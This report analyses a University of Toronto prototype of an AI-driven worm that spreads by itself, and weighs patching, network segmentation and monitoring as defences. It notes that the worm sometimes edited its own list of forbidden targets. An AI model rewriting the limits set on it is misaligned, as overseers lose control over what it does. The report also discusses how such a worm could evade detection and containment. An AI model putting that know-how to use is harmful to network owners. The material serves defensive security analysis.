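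Schneier expects the number of software flaws that AI systems find to keep rising for a while, then fall as the flaws run out. How high the number will go and how quickly it will fall are unknown. Weak passwords and careless setups would not run out in the same way, because people create new ones when they install machines.

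## The view that the answer is to fix more, and faster

Many people who took the Toronto worm seriously concluded, contrary to the Live Science headline, that the answer was to fix more software flaws, and faster. Gary McGraw told Goldman that the prototype was "bigger than Mythos", meaning Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed companies that spring. His advice was still "Fix your damn software." Ari Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire and now head of the start-up RunSybil, said in the same article that organisations that "continue to patch on human timelines" would fall behind.

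Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a company that specialises in security threats from AI. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, Lahav warns that companies have to patch as many flaws as possible and says they can use AI to help.

Bob Hutchins told Live Science that the worm's intelligence lies in how quickly it chooses and sequences attacks on weaknesses people have already identified. If so, the old remedies, including patching promptly, still work, but owners have less time to apply them.

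Papernot partly agrees. "We can no longer afford to hit 'ignore' on software updates," he says in the University of Toronto's announcement. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, he adds that fixes often exist but people don't apply them in time, and that society could invest much more in security. But he also says that defenders now have to anticipate every weakness a device might have. His three short-term recommendations in that interview are about testing AI models, international standards and reporting incidents, not patching.

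### Money or priorities

McGraw and Herbert-Voss disagree about why so many weaknesses stay open. McGraw argues that most security staff already know what they should be doing, but their employers don't pay for enough of it. McGraw sees Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, as the example to follow because the participants "spent literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs".

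Herbert-Voss doubts that spending alone would solve the problem. Most organisations have more flaws than they can fix, and the hard part is knowing which ones would let an attacker take control.

McGraw works for a nonprofit, whereas RunSybil sells AI agents that hack into customers' software to find its weaknesses. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* that the company has raised $40 million from investors led by Khosla Ventures. Herbert-Voss is therefore describing a problem that RunSybil is in business to solve, though the description may still be right.

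FakeCorp's weaknesses lend some support to both of them. At least eleven of the planted flaws were on the US government's public list of flaws under active attack, so an owner could have known without expert advice that they mattered. Owners who leave such flaws open probably lack staff, time or willingness, as McGraw suggests. But somebody had to look at one of FakeCorp's servers to discover that ordinary users could edit its backup script, and that this gave an intruder administrator control. That weakness would not have been on any public list.

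Prioritising which flaws to fix helps less against this worm than against attackers who prefer a few methods. If an owner fixes the ten most likely ways in, a worm that can try anything will move on to the eleventh. Prioritising still helps where one fix blocks several attacks.

AI may also give companies more security testing for their money. Fortune (2026) reports that a mock attack used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, and that it told a company what its defences had looked like six months earlier. The comparison favours the start-up profiled in the article, called A, which uses AI to attack its customers continuously and repair what it finds. But the Toronto experiment also suggests that testing can be cheap. With GPUs at $2 an hour, a network owner with similar software could test 33 machines for a week for roughly $700, not counting staff. The case against patching treats cheap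 attempts as the attacker's advantage, but the defender can make them just as cheaply.

Cheaper testing would produce longer lists of flaws, and people would still have to work through them. Gadi Evron, who heads the AI security firm Knostic, thinks time is the scarcest resource. In CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don’t need Mythos* (2026), Evron says organisations have "endless technology and security debt", meaning old problems they have put off fixing, and no longer have time to fix them slowly. Evron wants security staff to use AI coding agents to keep up.

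### Using AI to find and repair weaknesses

Guan and colleagues propose that defenders use AI at each stage of a repair. Defenders would start with penetration testing, in which the network's owner has an AI system attack it to find ways in. They also suggest fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what makes it fail.

The prototype's results suggest that it would do better as a tester than it did as a worm. In an average run it identified the weakness on about eight hosts that it then failed to take over, and a defender needs only to know the weakness. It was best at identifying privilege-escalation flaws on Linux, at 94% of cases, and worst at identifying mistakes in web applications, at 74%. Evron helped to create RAPTOR, an open-source set of AI agents for finding flaws, and CSO Online reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout have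 found zero-days with tools of this kind.

The owner next has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, because the Toronto model sometimes proposed weaknesses that did not exist. The researchers had a list of correct answers for FakeCorp, which an ordinary owner would not have for their own network. A successful attack confirms the flaw, but a failed attack proves little. A tester who trusted failed attacks would have judged the host with the Equifax flaw safe in 14 of the 15 runs.

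Someone then has to check that the patch stops the attack and that the machine still does its job. People often put off updates because they fear breaking something, so quick, reliable checks could save more time than faster downloads.

Guan and colleagues also want defenders to forecast when patches will arrive. An owner who expects a patch tomorrow might leave the affected service running, but one who expects to wait a month might switch it off. The researchers advise owners to set priorities by comparing how long they take to check and install a patch with how long a worm takes to spread. They expect worms to spread faster as models get faster, and on their project page they call rapid patching "an increasingly urgent capability gap".

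Their most ambitious suggestion is to adapt the prototype to find and patch weaknesses, though they have not reported building such a version. It should have an easier task than the worm, since the owner could give it administrator logins and it would not need to copy itself. But the worm sometimes edited its list of forbidden targets, so a repair tool with the same abilities would need limits it could not rewrite.

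In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and suggests that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells". This would involve machines whose owners had not agreed to it. The Welchia worm of 2003 is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

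Defenders can use stronger models than the worm can, because the worm's model has to fit on one stolen GPU. David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but did not work on the worm, told The New York Times that he favoured "broader distribution" of AI so that people could use it to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, and in June it said it would add 150 more.

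In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, asked experts about a related policy of giving vetted defenders a new model four months before everyone else can download it. The median expert thought this would lower the risk from worms compared with immediate release, though several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and concerned worms built on powerful new exploits, as WannaCry was. A head start would not help against the model in the Toronto worm, because anyone can already download that model.

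### How incomplete fixing can stop an outbreak

A network can stop a worm from spreading widely even if some hosts are still vulnerable. The outbreak grows only while each infected host infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, and vaccination can end an epidemic by pushing it below one even though some people remain unvaccinated.

Suppose each host can reach *k* others and the worm can enter a share *q* of them. Each infected host then infects an average of *R* = *kq* others. If a host can reach ten others and the worm can enter 30% of them, each infected host infects three more, those three infect nine, and the outbreak grows. Once repairs bring the share below 10%, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak shrinks.

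When *R* is below one, the worm dies out, but not at once. A single infected host leads to an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) infections, including itself. When *R* is above one, the worm may still die out early by chance, but if it takes off in a large network, it infects a share *z* of the vulnerable hosts, where *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). This is because an average of *Rz* infected hosts can reach any given vulnerable host, and the chance that none can is e^(−*Rz*).

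| Share of hosts the worm can enter | New infections per infected host (*R*) | Result in a large network where each host reaches ten others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3 | 28% of all hosts, if the outbreak takes off |
| 20% | 2 | 16% of all hosts, if it takes off |
| 15% | 1.5 | 9% of all hosts, if it takes off |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 hosts on average |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 hosts on average |

Cutting the share of vulnerable hosts from 30% to 15% reduces infections by more than two-thirds. Some unpatched machines also escape infection, because the worm never reaches a machine from which it could attack them.

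Papernot's advice to ordinary users depends partly on an effect like this. The University of Toronto's announcement points out that any device may hold information that helps the next attack, so securing one makes the whole network harder to break into. On FakeCorp, protecting a login stored on one machine could have blocked the planted route into a second machine, even if the owner had changed nothing on the second.

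The arithmetic assumes that every host has the same number of neighbours and that the weak ones are scattered at random. In a real network, a few machines connect to almost everything, and a worm that captures one of them can spread much further than the average suggests. The arithmetic also assumes that no new weaknesses appear and that a stolen administrator password does not suddenly give access to every machine. It leaves out owners who notice an infected machine and disconnect it, which would lower *R*.

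Repeated attempts matter most for the Toronto worm. Suppose a single attack works on 5% of hosts, giving an *R* of 0.5. If the worm can try each host three times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, it will enter about 14% of them and *R* will rise to 1.4. But retrying can't break into a host that has no usable weakness. If fewer than 10% of hosts have one, *R* stays below 1 however many times the worm tries.

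The threshold also depends on how many machines each host can reach. Every FakeCorp host could reach the other 32, so the outbreak would have shrunk only if the worm could enter less than about 3% of them, or one machine. On such a network, completely repairing a machine protects it and perhaps a few others that depend on its passwords, but the worm still reaches nearly all the rest.

### When hosts have several ways in

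The main reply to this view is that a host can remain open to the worm after some of its flaws are repaired. The threshold concerns the share of hosts that the worm can enter, and closing some of the ways into a host may hardly lower its chance of infection, as the several-ways-in formula shows. Suppose each host can reach ten others and has five independent ways in, each of which works 30% of the time. *R* is then 8.3. Closing four of the five on every machine would take a huge amount of work and lower *R* only to 3, so the outbreak would still grow.

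It shrinks if the owner also closes the last way into more than two-thirds of those machines. If that way in works 70% of the time, as it might after a week of retrying, the owner has to close it on about 86% of them.

How an owner distributes repairs therefore matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an owner has 100 hosts, each with five ways in, and can make 200 repairs. With two repairs on every host, the worm can capture about 66 hosts if each way in works 30% of the time, or 97 if it works 70% of the time. If the owner instead makes all five repairs on 40 hosts and none on the rest, the worm can capture about 50 hosts at the 30% rate, or 60 at the 70% rate. This assumes that every repair takes the same effort. In practice, an owner can often send one update to every machine at once, and should do so even if it closes only one way in.

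The objection that a worm has several ways into each machine is strongest on neglected networks, where most machines have many unrelated weaknesses and nearly all remain open to attack after a round of patching. It is weaker on well-kept networks, where the next patch often closes a machine's last weakness. Patching can then start to push the worm's spread below the threshold it needs to sustain itself, provided that each host can reach only a few others.

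Devices that owners rarely update could let a worm spread even on a well-maintained network. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that smart devices are especially vulnerable because they get fewer and less thorough patches. Connected devices made up 12% of FakeCorp's hosts, and the worm captured them about five times in six. If a host could reach ten machines on a network with the same mix, an average of about one would be a device the worm could capture. That alone would put *R* at about one, even if every server and workstation were fully repaired.

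## The view that defenders should limit how far a worm can spread

If some machines will always be open to attack, their owner can expect to lose a few and limit what each one can reach. This is the main alternative to relying on patches. Guan and colleagues, the Toronto researchers, support it and write on their project page that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". Segmentation means dividing a network so that each machine can connect only to the few others it needs. Forrester considers micro-segmentation, which does this host by host, essential for containing worms of this kind.

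The researchers did not test segmentation. FakeCorp stayed undivided in every run, so their statement is a prediction.

Few people propose limiting a worm's spread as a replacement for patching. Guan and colleagues say there is no single defence against the worm, and CyberInsider's *Researchers built AI worm that can adapt to infect diverse devices* lists segmentation, strong passwords and multifactor authentication alongside "aggressive patching practices".

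### What dividing a network does

On a divided network, a firewall between the zones drops every connection that isn't on its permitted list. This interrupts the worm at its earliest stages, because it can't find hosts in other zones when it surveys the network, and any attack it sends them never arrives.

Limiting which machines can contact a host protects it whatever its flaws. A server with five ways in, including a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, is safe from a machine that cannot contact it. This is the best argument for this view, because patching can't protect a server from undiscovered flaws. Mitchell Spicer, a co-founder of the company Revelion AI, told Mousicos that the more connected an environment is, the more routes an attacker may have.

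Segmentation might also keep copies of the Toronto worm from reaching the GPU machines they use for reasoning. If a camera can connect only to its video server, a copy on the camera can query a GPU machine only if the worm also captures that server and relays the queries through it. Copies also share stolen passwords over the network, so blocking traffic between two zones would keep copies in one from using passwords found in the other.

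The researchers' containment of their own experiment is the closest thing to a test of this view. Fifteen FakeCorps ran on shared equipment, and a firewall let the machines within each one communicate with one another but not with machines in the others. The barriers held, which is encouraging, but this was an easy case for segmentation because the companies did no business with one another, so the firewall needed no exceptions for ordinary work.

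That firewall ran outside the virtual machines, beyond the worm's reach, but many micro-segmentation products run on the hosts themselves. A worm with administrator control of a host can delete the rules there, but the rules on its next target still apply. These products therefore have to filter incoming connections as well as outgoing ones.

### Three zones of eleven

Suppose an outbreak starts on one of FakeCorp's 33 hosts, although in the experiment it started on a separate machine. On the flat network, that host can reach the other 32. If the owner divides the network into three closed zones of eleven hosts, it can reach only ten others, and the outbreak cannot spread beyond the eleven hosts in that zone, however many weaknesses they have and however long the worm keeps trying.

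Closed zones are rarely practical. Suppose a web server in the first zone needs a database in the second, so the owner permits that one connection. The worm can cross if it takes over the web server and then breaks into the database through that connection. From the database it can attack the rest of the second zone, so the limit doubles to 22.

Next, suppose that one administrator password works in every zone and the worm finds it on the first machine. The password doesn't open any new connections, so the limit stays at 22. But the worm no longer needs a weakness on each host, because it can log in to any host it can reach. When the researchers gave the worm administrator logins in a separate experiment, ordinary copying worked in 30 of 32 attempts.

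When one password works on every machine, it is usually because someone manages them all from a single computer. If that computer is in the first zone and is allowed to connect to every host, the limit returns to 33.

| Layout | Most hosts the worm can infect | Rough average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat network | 33 | 21 |
| Three closed zones | 11 | 7 |
| One permitted link between two zones | 22 | 10 |
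| The same link, plus a stolen administrator password | 22 | 19 |
| The same, plus a management machine that can reach every host | 33 | 30 |

The averages assume that the outbreak starts in the first zone, on a machine other than the web server or the management machine. In the first three rows, the worm has a 62% chance of infecting each host it can reach, which is its average on FakeCorp. That gives it a 38% chance of capturing both the web server and the database, so the permitted link doubles the limit but adds only about three hosts to the average. In the last two rows, the chance of infecting each host is 94%, based on the 30 successes in 32 attempts, and the permitted link accepts administrator logins.

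These averages could be too low or too high. With fewer targets, the worm could try each one more often and might capture more than 62% of them. But a closed zone might contain no suitable GPU, in which case the worm couldn't run its AI model there. The limits in the middle column don't depend on either possibility, as long as the firewall works.

The example suggests that an owner should put at least as much effort into the exceptions as into the zones. If the permitted link accepts only database queries and the database has no weakness in that service, the worm cannot spread through the link. If the link also accepts administrator logins, the worm needs only one stolen password to spread through it.

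Smaller zones also help while an outbreak is still growing. If each host can reach ten others instead of 32, about 10% of machines must be weak before an outbreak starts to grow, up from about 3%. Links between zones reduce this benefit. Suppose each infected machine infects an average of 0.8 others in its own zone. An outbreak confined to one zone would then die out. If each also infects an average of 0.3 machines in a neighbouring zone, the total is 1.1 and the outbreak grows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar example for compromised AI agents, using assumed numbers. Links between two groups bring the combined growth figure to 1.092. Isolating the groups and removing whatever lets an infection persist lowers it to 0.381.

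### The run with the leaked passwords

Guan and colleagues excluded from their results a run in which the worm spread rapidly using leaked administrator passwords. That run is the best evidence that passwords matter as much as network layout.

FakeCorp's network was flat in this run, as in all the others, so the worm could already contact every host. Its usual obstacle was getting into them, since about two attempts in three failed. With administrator logins, it could skip both the search for a foothold and the privilege escalation.

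The one surviving copy could start a second outbreak because the passwords still worked. Changing them might not have been enough, since the prototype routinely added its own login keys to machines, and such keys keep working after a password change.

This run was extreme because the file covered the whole network, and no other run turned up logins like these. But real companies do have machines that hold logins for many others, such as servers that install software or make backups. The researchers say the run shows what could happen if a worm reached one. On a divided network, a machine like that is also likely to have permission to cross every boundary.

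### Passwords and permission checks

Giving every account its own password keeps a worm from using one stolen password on several machines. On FakeCorp, the planted route into eight of the 33 hosts depended on a working login that the worm had found or cracked elsewhere, either to get into the host or to gain administrator control of it. Two more hosts had weak or default passwords.

Multifactor authentication goes further, since a stolen password is useless without a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. It works well for people, but programs also log in to one another, often when nobody is there to approve the request, and those accounts usually have only a password or a key. Many printers and cameras don't support a second proof.

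Zero trust extends checks from logins to every request. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* explains that this means no longer trusting anything merely because it is inside the network. Typically, a gateway in front of each application checks who is making the request, which device they are using, and whether their account may use the application. Controlling one machine therefore does not by itself give the worm access to the next.

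A gateway that required a login would have closed the planted route into three FakeCorp hosts: a server whose container-management service took commands from anyone, a machine running a programming notebook with no login, and the industrial sensor. The worm took over each of them in 13 or 14 of the 15 runs.

Zero trust is weaker against a worm that has taken over a machine while an authorised person is using it. The worm can send requests in that person's name from their approved device, and the checks will pass. The damage then depends on what that person is allowed to do, so these designs also give each account as few rights as possible.

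### Filters, fewer programs and decoys

Virtual patching protects a system that its owner cannot update. A filter in front of the system inspects incoming traffic and drops requests that would trigger a known flaw. The flaw remains, but the worm can't use it to enter the system.

A network filter cannot block attacks on some flaws. The two recent Linux flaws on FakeCorp mattered only after the worm had logged in, when the attack ran on the machine itself and the filter had nothing to inspect. A filter also has to sit between the target and its neighbours, because traffic between two machines inside the building never passes through a filter at the company's internet connection.

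A worm that writes its own attack code may get past a filter that looks for the text of one published exploit, because it can attack the same flaw in a different way. A better filter looks for what any attack on that flaw must contain, but it takes more skill to write. Like an ordinary patch, a virtual patch covers only one flaw, so Vazdar's objection applies to it too.

The results for individual hosts give a rough idea of how much of the worm's success these measures could have affected:

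| Measure | Hosts whose planted route it could have closed | Takeovers of those hosts, out of 337 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different, strong password for every account | 10 | 99 |
| A filter in front of network services with published flaws | 10 | 106 |
| A login on every service that had none | 3 | 40 |

Together these hosts account for 73% of the takeovers. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that the measures never fail and that the worm finds no other way in. Changing a password or adding a login is technically a fix, so much of this view overlaps with the advice to fix more weaknesses. The two views differ mainly over weaknesses that nobody has found or that nobody can repair, against which only segmentation helps directly.

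Guan and colleagues also advise owners to keep as little software as possible on each host. Attackers can't exploit a program that isn't installed, and owners don't have to patch it. One of FakeCorp's Windows servers had a well-known flaw in its printing service, and the worm took over that server in ten of the 15 runs. Many servers never print anything, so their owners could switch the service off.

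A machine with little software installed can also hinder the copying stage, because it lacks components the worm needs to run. If an owner stops servers from downloading software freely, the worm would have to bring everything it needs with it.

Decoys are fake machines, files or logins that no employee has any reason to touch. Forrester suggests them as an extra layer, under the name "deception technology". They mainly serve to raise an alarm, but they could also waste this worm's computing time. Each run used about 336 GPU-hours and made about 66 attempts, or roughly five GPU-hours per attempt, and an attack on a decoy would use about as much. The worm also tended to report weaknesses that hosts did not have, so it might keep attacking a decoy that had none.

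Fake passwords might work even better, since the worm shares every login it finds and many copies could try the same planted password. This is speculation, because nobody has set decoys for the Toronto worm. A decoy that the worm could capture would also give it another machine.

### Keeping work going during a breach

Like the others, Gadi Evron assumes that some machines will be compromised, but he takes the idea further. Security teams often track how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes known. Evron told CSO Online that organisations will soon need other measurements, such as how well they "handle regularly occurring, concurrent data breaches while minimizing impact on daily operations".

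Evron gives no formula for this measure. One version would record how much of its normal work an organisation completes while handling several break-ins at once, and how long it takes to recover. This could be more useful than counting infected machines, since most of the NHS trusts that WannaCry disrupted were not counted as infected.

Segmentation should improve a score of this kind. If a host on a flat network is infected, the owner may have to disconnect everything. If the network is divided into three closed zones, the owner can shut down a third of it and keep the rest working. Recovery matters as much, and it also depends on passwords. If staff can delete the backups with the everyday administrator password, a worm that steals that password can delete them too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives this warning about AI agents, and adds that the same credentials could be used to reinfect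 machines that staff have just rebuilt.

Evron's measurement suits attacks that stop work better than attacks that steal information, because reopening a hospital quickly does not undo the theft of its medical records. An organisation that gets good at working through breaches may also become too relaxed about having them.

### What segmentation costs and where it fails

Dividing a network takes a lot of work because someone has to find out which machines need to connect to one another. There are 1,056 possible connections among 33 hosts, counting each direction separately, and 999,000 among a thousand. Most are unnecessary, but if the owner blocks one that the payroll system uses once a month, staff go unpaid until someone finds the cause. Owners under pressure tend to permit too many connections, and as the example showed, one overly broad exception can double the number of machines at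 risk.

The case for segmentation is strongest for old equipment that can't get patches, but that equipment is also some of the hardest to isolate. A hospital scanner, for example, has to send its images to doctors. The hospital can limit the scanner to a single connection, to the server that stores the images, but that server then needs protecting too.

The controls are also software, with their own flaws and setup mistakes. Attackers have often broken into companies through firewalls and remote-access systems that the owners had not patched. An owner who relies on segmentation therefore still has to quickly patch the equipment that enforces it, because a worm that took over a central firewall could rewrite the rules for every zone.

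Even the Toronto researchers, specialists who had built their barriers specifically to hold a worm, made a small mistake. When they reviewed the experiment afterward, they found that one firewall rule judged traffic by the address the sender gave instead of the connection it arrived on. A machine under the worm's control could have forged an address and sent messages past the rule, though it could not have received replies. The researchers rated the risk as low and published a correction. An ordinary IT department, which has hundreds of rules to manage, will make worse mistakes.

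An adaptive worm may also be better than older ones at finding the exceptions. The prototype's software was built to recognise when a network was filtering its traffic. Once, a copy could not download components over an encrypted connection because it lacked a certificate that the laboratory's network required. It switched without prompting to unencrypted downloads, which the network also allowed. The obstacle was an oversight by the researchers, not a defence, but a worm would need the same kind of troubleshooting to find a permitted route between two zones. It would still fail if there were no such route.

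Some of the enthusiasm for segmentation comes from companies that sell it. *Autonomous, Adaptive AI Worms Are Here. Are You Breach Ready Yet?*, from the segmentation vendor ColorTokens, asks readers to imagine a chief executive forwarding news of the worm to the head of security. It describes a worm that can "hide" and take over a network "at machine speed", although the prototype was slow and did not conceal itself. Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a session with its analyst.

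A vendor's interest is a reason to ask for results, but it doesn't make the advice wrong, and the researchers give the same advice. They could produce those results fairly easily. They plan to release their test network, and rerunning the worm on it with three zones and a few permitted links would show how far the 62% falls.

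## The view that ordinary monitoring would have caught this worm

Monitoring, unlike segmentation, limits the damage only if someone notices the worm and disconnects the infected machines in time. Nobody was monitoring FakeCorp, so several outside experts think the results are weak evidence of how the worm would spread on a monitored network.

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the study was at best a laboratory proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment". Agee thinks it shows the approach is possible, but not that it would work reliably against a company with normal or even minimal defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of Dvuln, which tests clients' security by attacking them, told Goldman that real companies have monitoring, authentication barriers and "operational friction" that could change the outcome dramatically.

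Bob Hutchins objected more to how people described the worm. He called the claim that it could potentially target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". The University of Toronto makes a similar claim in its announcement: "Every online device is a potential target." This is true in the sense that a worm can aim at any device it can contact, but many readers will take it to mean that the worm could capture any device, which FakeCorp can't support. The university also says that current cyber defences are not yet ready for the threat, although the researchers tested none of them.

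None of the three dismisses the research. Agee calls the attack important, O'Reilly has "no doubt" that AI-driven spread is a real and growing capability, and Hutchins says this is exactly the kind of work academics should do.

### Two conclusions about defended networks

Given its test conditions, the study does not show that a defended network would fall. Guan and colleagues accept this, writing that their results do not measure the worm's ability "to persist under active defensive monitoring".

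The other conclusion, that a defended network would hold, does not follow, because an experiment without defences provides no evidence about how well defences work. Agee keeps to the first conclusion and adds only that basic monitoring "could flag some of that behavior". Forrester goes further, predicting that this version would probably have been easy to detect in a real company because it moved slowly and had no mature means of evasion. The case for that prediction depends on what the worm did that a defender could have noticed.

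### What there was to notice

Guan and colleagues list three consistent signs of the worm. Infected machines reported back over unusual network ports, and the worm automatically added its own login keys to machines and reused the same credentials across hosts. Agee adds network scanning, repeated attempts to exploit flaws, and privilege escalation.

Two kinds of tool could pick up these signs. Endpoint detection runs on each host and records what happens there. Network monitoring records which machines connect to one another and how much data they exchange.

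| What the worm does | Would endpoint detection typically record it? | Would network monitoring? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans for hosts and services | Sometimes | Yes |
| Attacks a host repeatedly and fails | Yes | Often |
| Escalates its privileges | Yes | No |
| Adds its own login keys | Yes | No |
| Uses one login on many hosts | Yes | Sometimes |
| Connects to unusual ports | Yes | Yes |
| Sends queries to a GPU machine | Sometimes | Yes |
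| Copies the AI model to another machine | Sometimes | Yes |

Failed attacks would have given a defender many chances to detect the worm. In an average week-long run, about 44 of roughly 66 attempts to take over a host failed, or about one failure every four hours. Each attempt also involved many commands, so there were far more suspicious events than attempts.

The worm would probably be easier to detect on a network with fewer weaknesses. On FakeCorp, where every host had a weakness, it needed about three attempts per captured host. If only one host in ten had a weakness and the worm spread its attempts evenly, it would need about 30 per captured host. If each attempt had a 5% chance of being detected, the worm would have an 86% chance of making three attempts unnoticed, but only a 21% chance of making 30. Fixing weaknesses therefore makes monitoring more effective, even if some hosts remain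 open to attack.

O'Reilly's main technical point is that a worm running its own model has to move large files around the network. The Toronto model fits in 80 gigabytes of memory, and a file of that size would take about 11 minutes to cross an ordinary one-gigabit office connection. A transfer like that between two machines that rarely exchange data should stand out.

However, this sign would not have appeared in the 15 main runs, because the model stayed in the shared pool of GPUs. The sign may also be weakest on machines with powerful GPUs, which are the most useful to the worm, because their owners often download large models for AI work. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its model again from a public site instead of carrying a copy. On a machine used for AI work, that download might look ordinary.

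O'Reilly expects this advantage to shrink as models get smaller. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Stored at half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film.

The worm's queries to its model might be a better sign. A copy on a machine without a GPU has to send all of its queries over the network, and there is no obvious reason for a printer to contact a GPU workstation hundreds of times. A defender who noticed this could follow the queries to other infected machines. But this sign would also disappear if the model became small enough to run on every host.

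### From a sign to a disconnected machine

Endpoint detection software typically records which programs start, who logs in, which important files change and where the host connects. It sends these records to a central server, which compares them with known attack patterns and the host's usual behaviour. A single failed login means little, but a run of them followed by a new login key and an unfamiliar program is suspicious enough for the server to raise an alert.

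An analyst then decides whether the alert is real. If it is, the analyst isolates the machine, usually by setting its endpoint software to block every connection except the one to the central server. The worm can no longer spread from there, but staff can still examine the machine.

Keeping the records elsewhere also protects them from a worm with administrator control, which could falsify logs stored on the host. Such a worm might also switch off the endpoint software, but a host that suddenly stops reporting is a reason for an alert.

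Monitoring software does its part in seconds or minutes, but people take longer to respond, especially at night and at weekends, and many security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate. Most products can isolate a host automatically, but organizations hesitate to allow this on every machine because a false alarm could disconnect the payroll server on payday.

Even an overworked team would have had many chances to catch the Toronto worm, which made about 9.5 attempts a day and took about five days to reach half the network. If each attempt independently has a probability *d* of leading someone to respond, the chance of at least one response in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

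| Chance that one attempt leads to a response (*d*) | Chance of a response within one day, with about 3 hosts infected | Chance within five days, with about 16 infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 39% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 38% |

The middle row could describe a team that receives one alert per attempt and has time to investigate one alert in twenty, chosen at random. A real team would investigate the most serious alerts first and should do better. The retry argument also applies to detection, because each new attempt to get in gives the defender another chance to notice the worm.

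The independence assumption favours the defender, because blind spots tend to hide many attempts at once. Endpoint detection installed only on Windows machines would have covered four of FakeCorp's 33 hosts. The worm could then have attacked the Linux machines all week without endpoint detection recording it.

Even after noticing the worm, staff would have to find every copy, because one missed copy can restart the outbreak, as in the run with the leaked passwords. If seven copies are running and staff have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 48% chance of finding them all.

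The worm spread slowly enough that staff would have had time to make up for mistakes. At its average pace of about 3.3 new hosts a day, it would infect about one more machine during an eight-hour delay in responding, and eight or nine more if the delay lasted from Friday evening to Monday morning. A worm ten times faster could infect about 11 machines in eight hours, a third of the network.

Guan and colleagues likewise write that the worm's pace gives defenders more time to respond, but that this time will shrink as hardware and models improve. Forrester expects faster attacks to be harder to detect from behaviour. It also warns that AI may help attackers produce unfamiliar tools faster than defenders can classify them, which would make human analysts the bottleneck. It suggests using AI agents to sort and investigate alerts. This could shorten the delay, but some will remain if a company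 still waits for a person to approve isolating each machine.

### Machines that nobody watches

Most cameras and printers can't run endpoint detection, and makers of endpoint software eventually stop supporting old operating systems. Despite these gaps, a company can still detect the worm on its network. A copy on a camera has to attack other machines, and any of those with endpoint detection can raise an alert. Network monitoring can also cover the camera if the company has sensors inside the building as well as at its internet connection.

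Homes and small businesses often monitor none of their machines. In the eNCA interview, Papernot says an AI-driven worm could launch attacks from a computer in a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement. Agee and O'Reilly were talking about companies, so this doesn't contradict them, but a company with good monitoring could still face repeated attacks from infected machines that nobody is cleaning up.

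Infection on this scale has happened without AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) describes Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that numbered more than two million at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf as the basis for their estimate of how an AI worm might spread. They expect such a worm to take days to copy itself, but this slowness gives little protection if nobody is monitoring the devices.

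The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough because it draws on one type of gadget and one past outbreak. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic simplified its replication tests and removed some security steps.

### A worm that hides

The researchers' main reply to the sceptics is that they deliberately left out hiding features. The prototype did not encrypt its communications, change its code to avoid recognition or remove traces of its activity. Guan and colleagues say the signs they list belong to their prototype and are not "inherent properties of AI-driven worms". They write that a future attacker could direct the same reasoning towards evading detection, for example by cleaning logs or making the worm's traffic resemble normal traffic.

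This argument is convincing for some of the signs, such as the unusual ports, which another designer could choose not to use. But the worm has to contact machines to find out what they run, and many of its attacks will fail as long as its attack code is unreliable. An attacker could disguise or reduce this activity but could not remove all of it.

The sceptics can also reply that nobody has shown a stealthy version of the worm. Guan and colleagues write that their core finding holds regardless of the features they withheld. That is true of the finding that a worm can reason, copy itself and use stolen computing power, but not of the 62% figure, which might have been much lower if somebody had been watching.

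The worm's skill at breaking in also doesn't show that it would be good at hiding. It got past its mistakes by trying again. A failed attack usually wastes some computing time, but a failed attempt to hide may alert the security team. A model that gets things right one time in three can therefore be good at breaking in and still be bad at hiding.

But a worm might not need its model to work out how to hide. On their project page, Guan and colleagues describe the features they omitted as "standard malware capabilities". A criminal could write the hiding routines in advance, as the researchers did for copying the worm. Defenders have years of experience with standard hiding methods, so adding them would make the worm harder to detect but not undetectable.

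If the worm slowed to a quarter of its FakeCorp pace to avoid detection, it would need about 20 days to reach half the network. It would still have to make about the same number of attempts, so slowing down would help only if each attempt became less noticeable. The owner would also have more time to fix the weaknesses the worm exploits. Microsoft, for example, releases security patches every month.

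## What patches would have closed, and whether they arrive in time

Extra time to patch helps an owner only if there is something to patch. On 10 of FakeCorp's 33 hosts, the planted foothold was a published flaw (one listed in the public CVE catalogue), so a patch could have closed it. On five more, the worm needed a published flaw only for privilege escalation. The other 18 hosts had no published flaw anywhere in the planted route, so installing every available patch would not have closed any of those routes.

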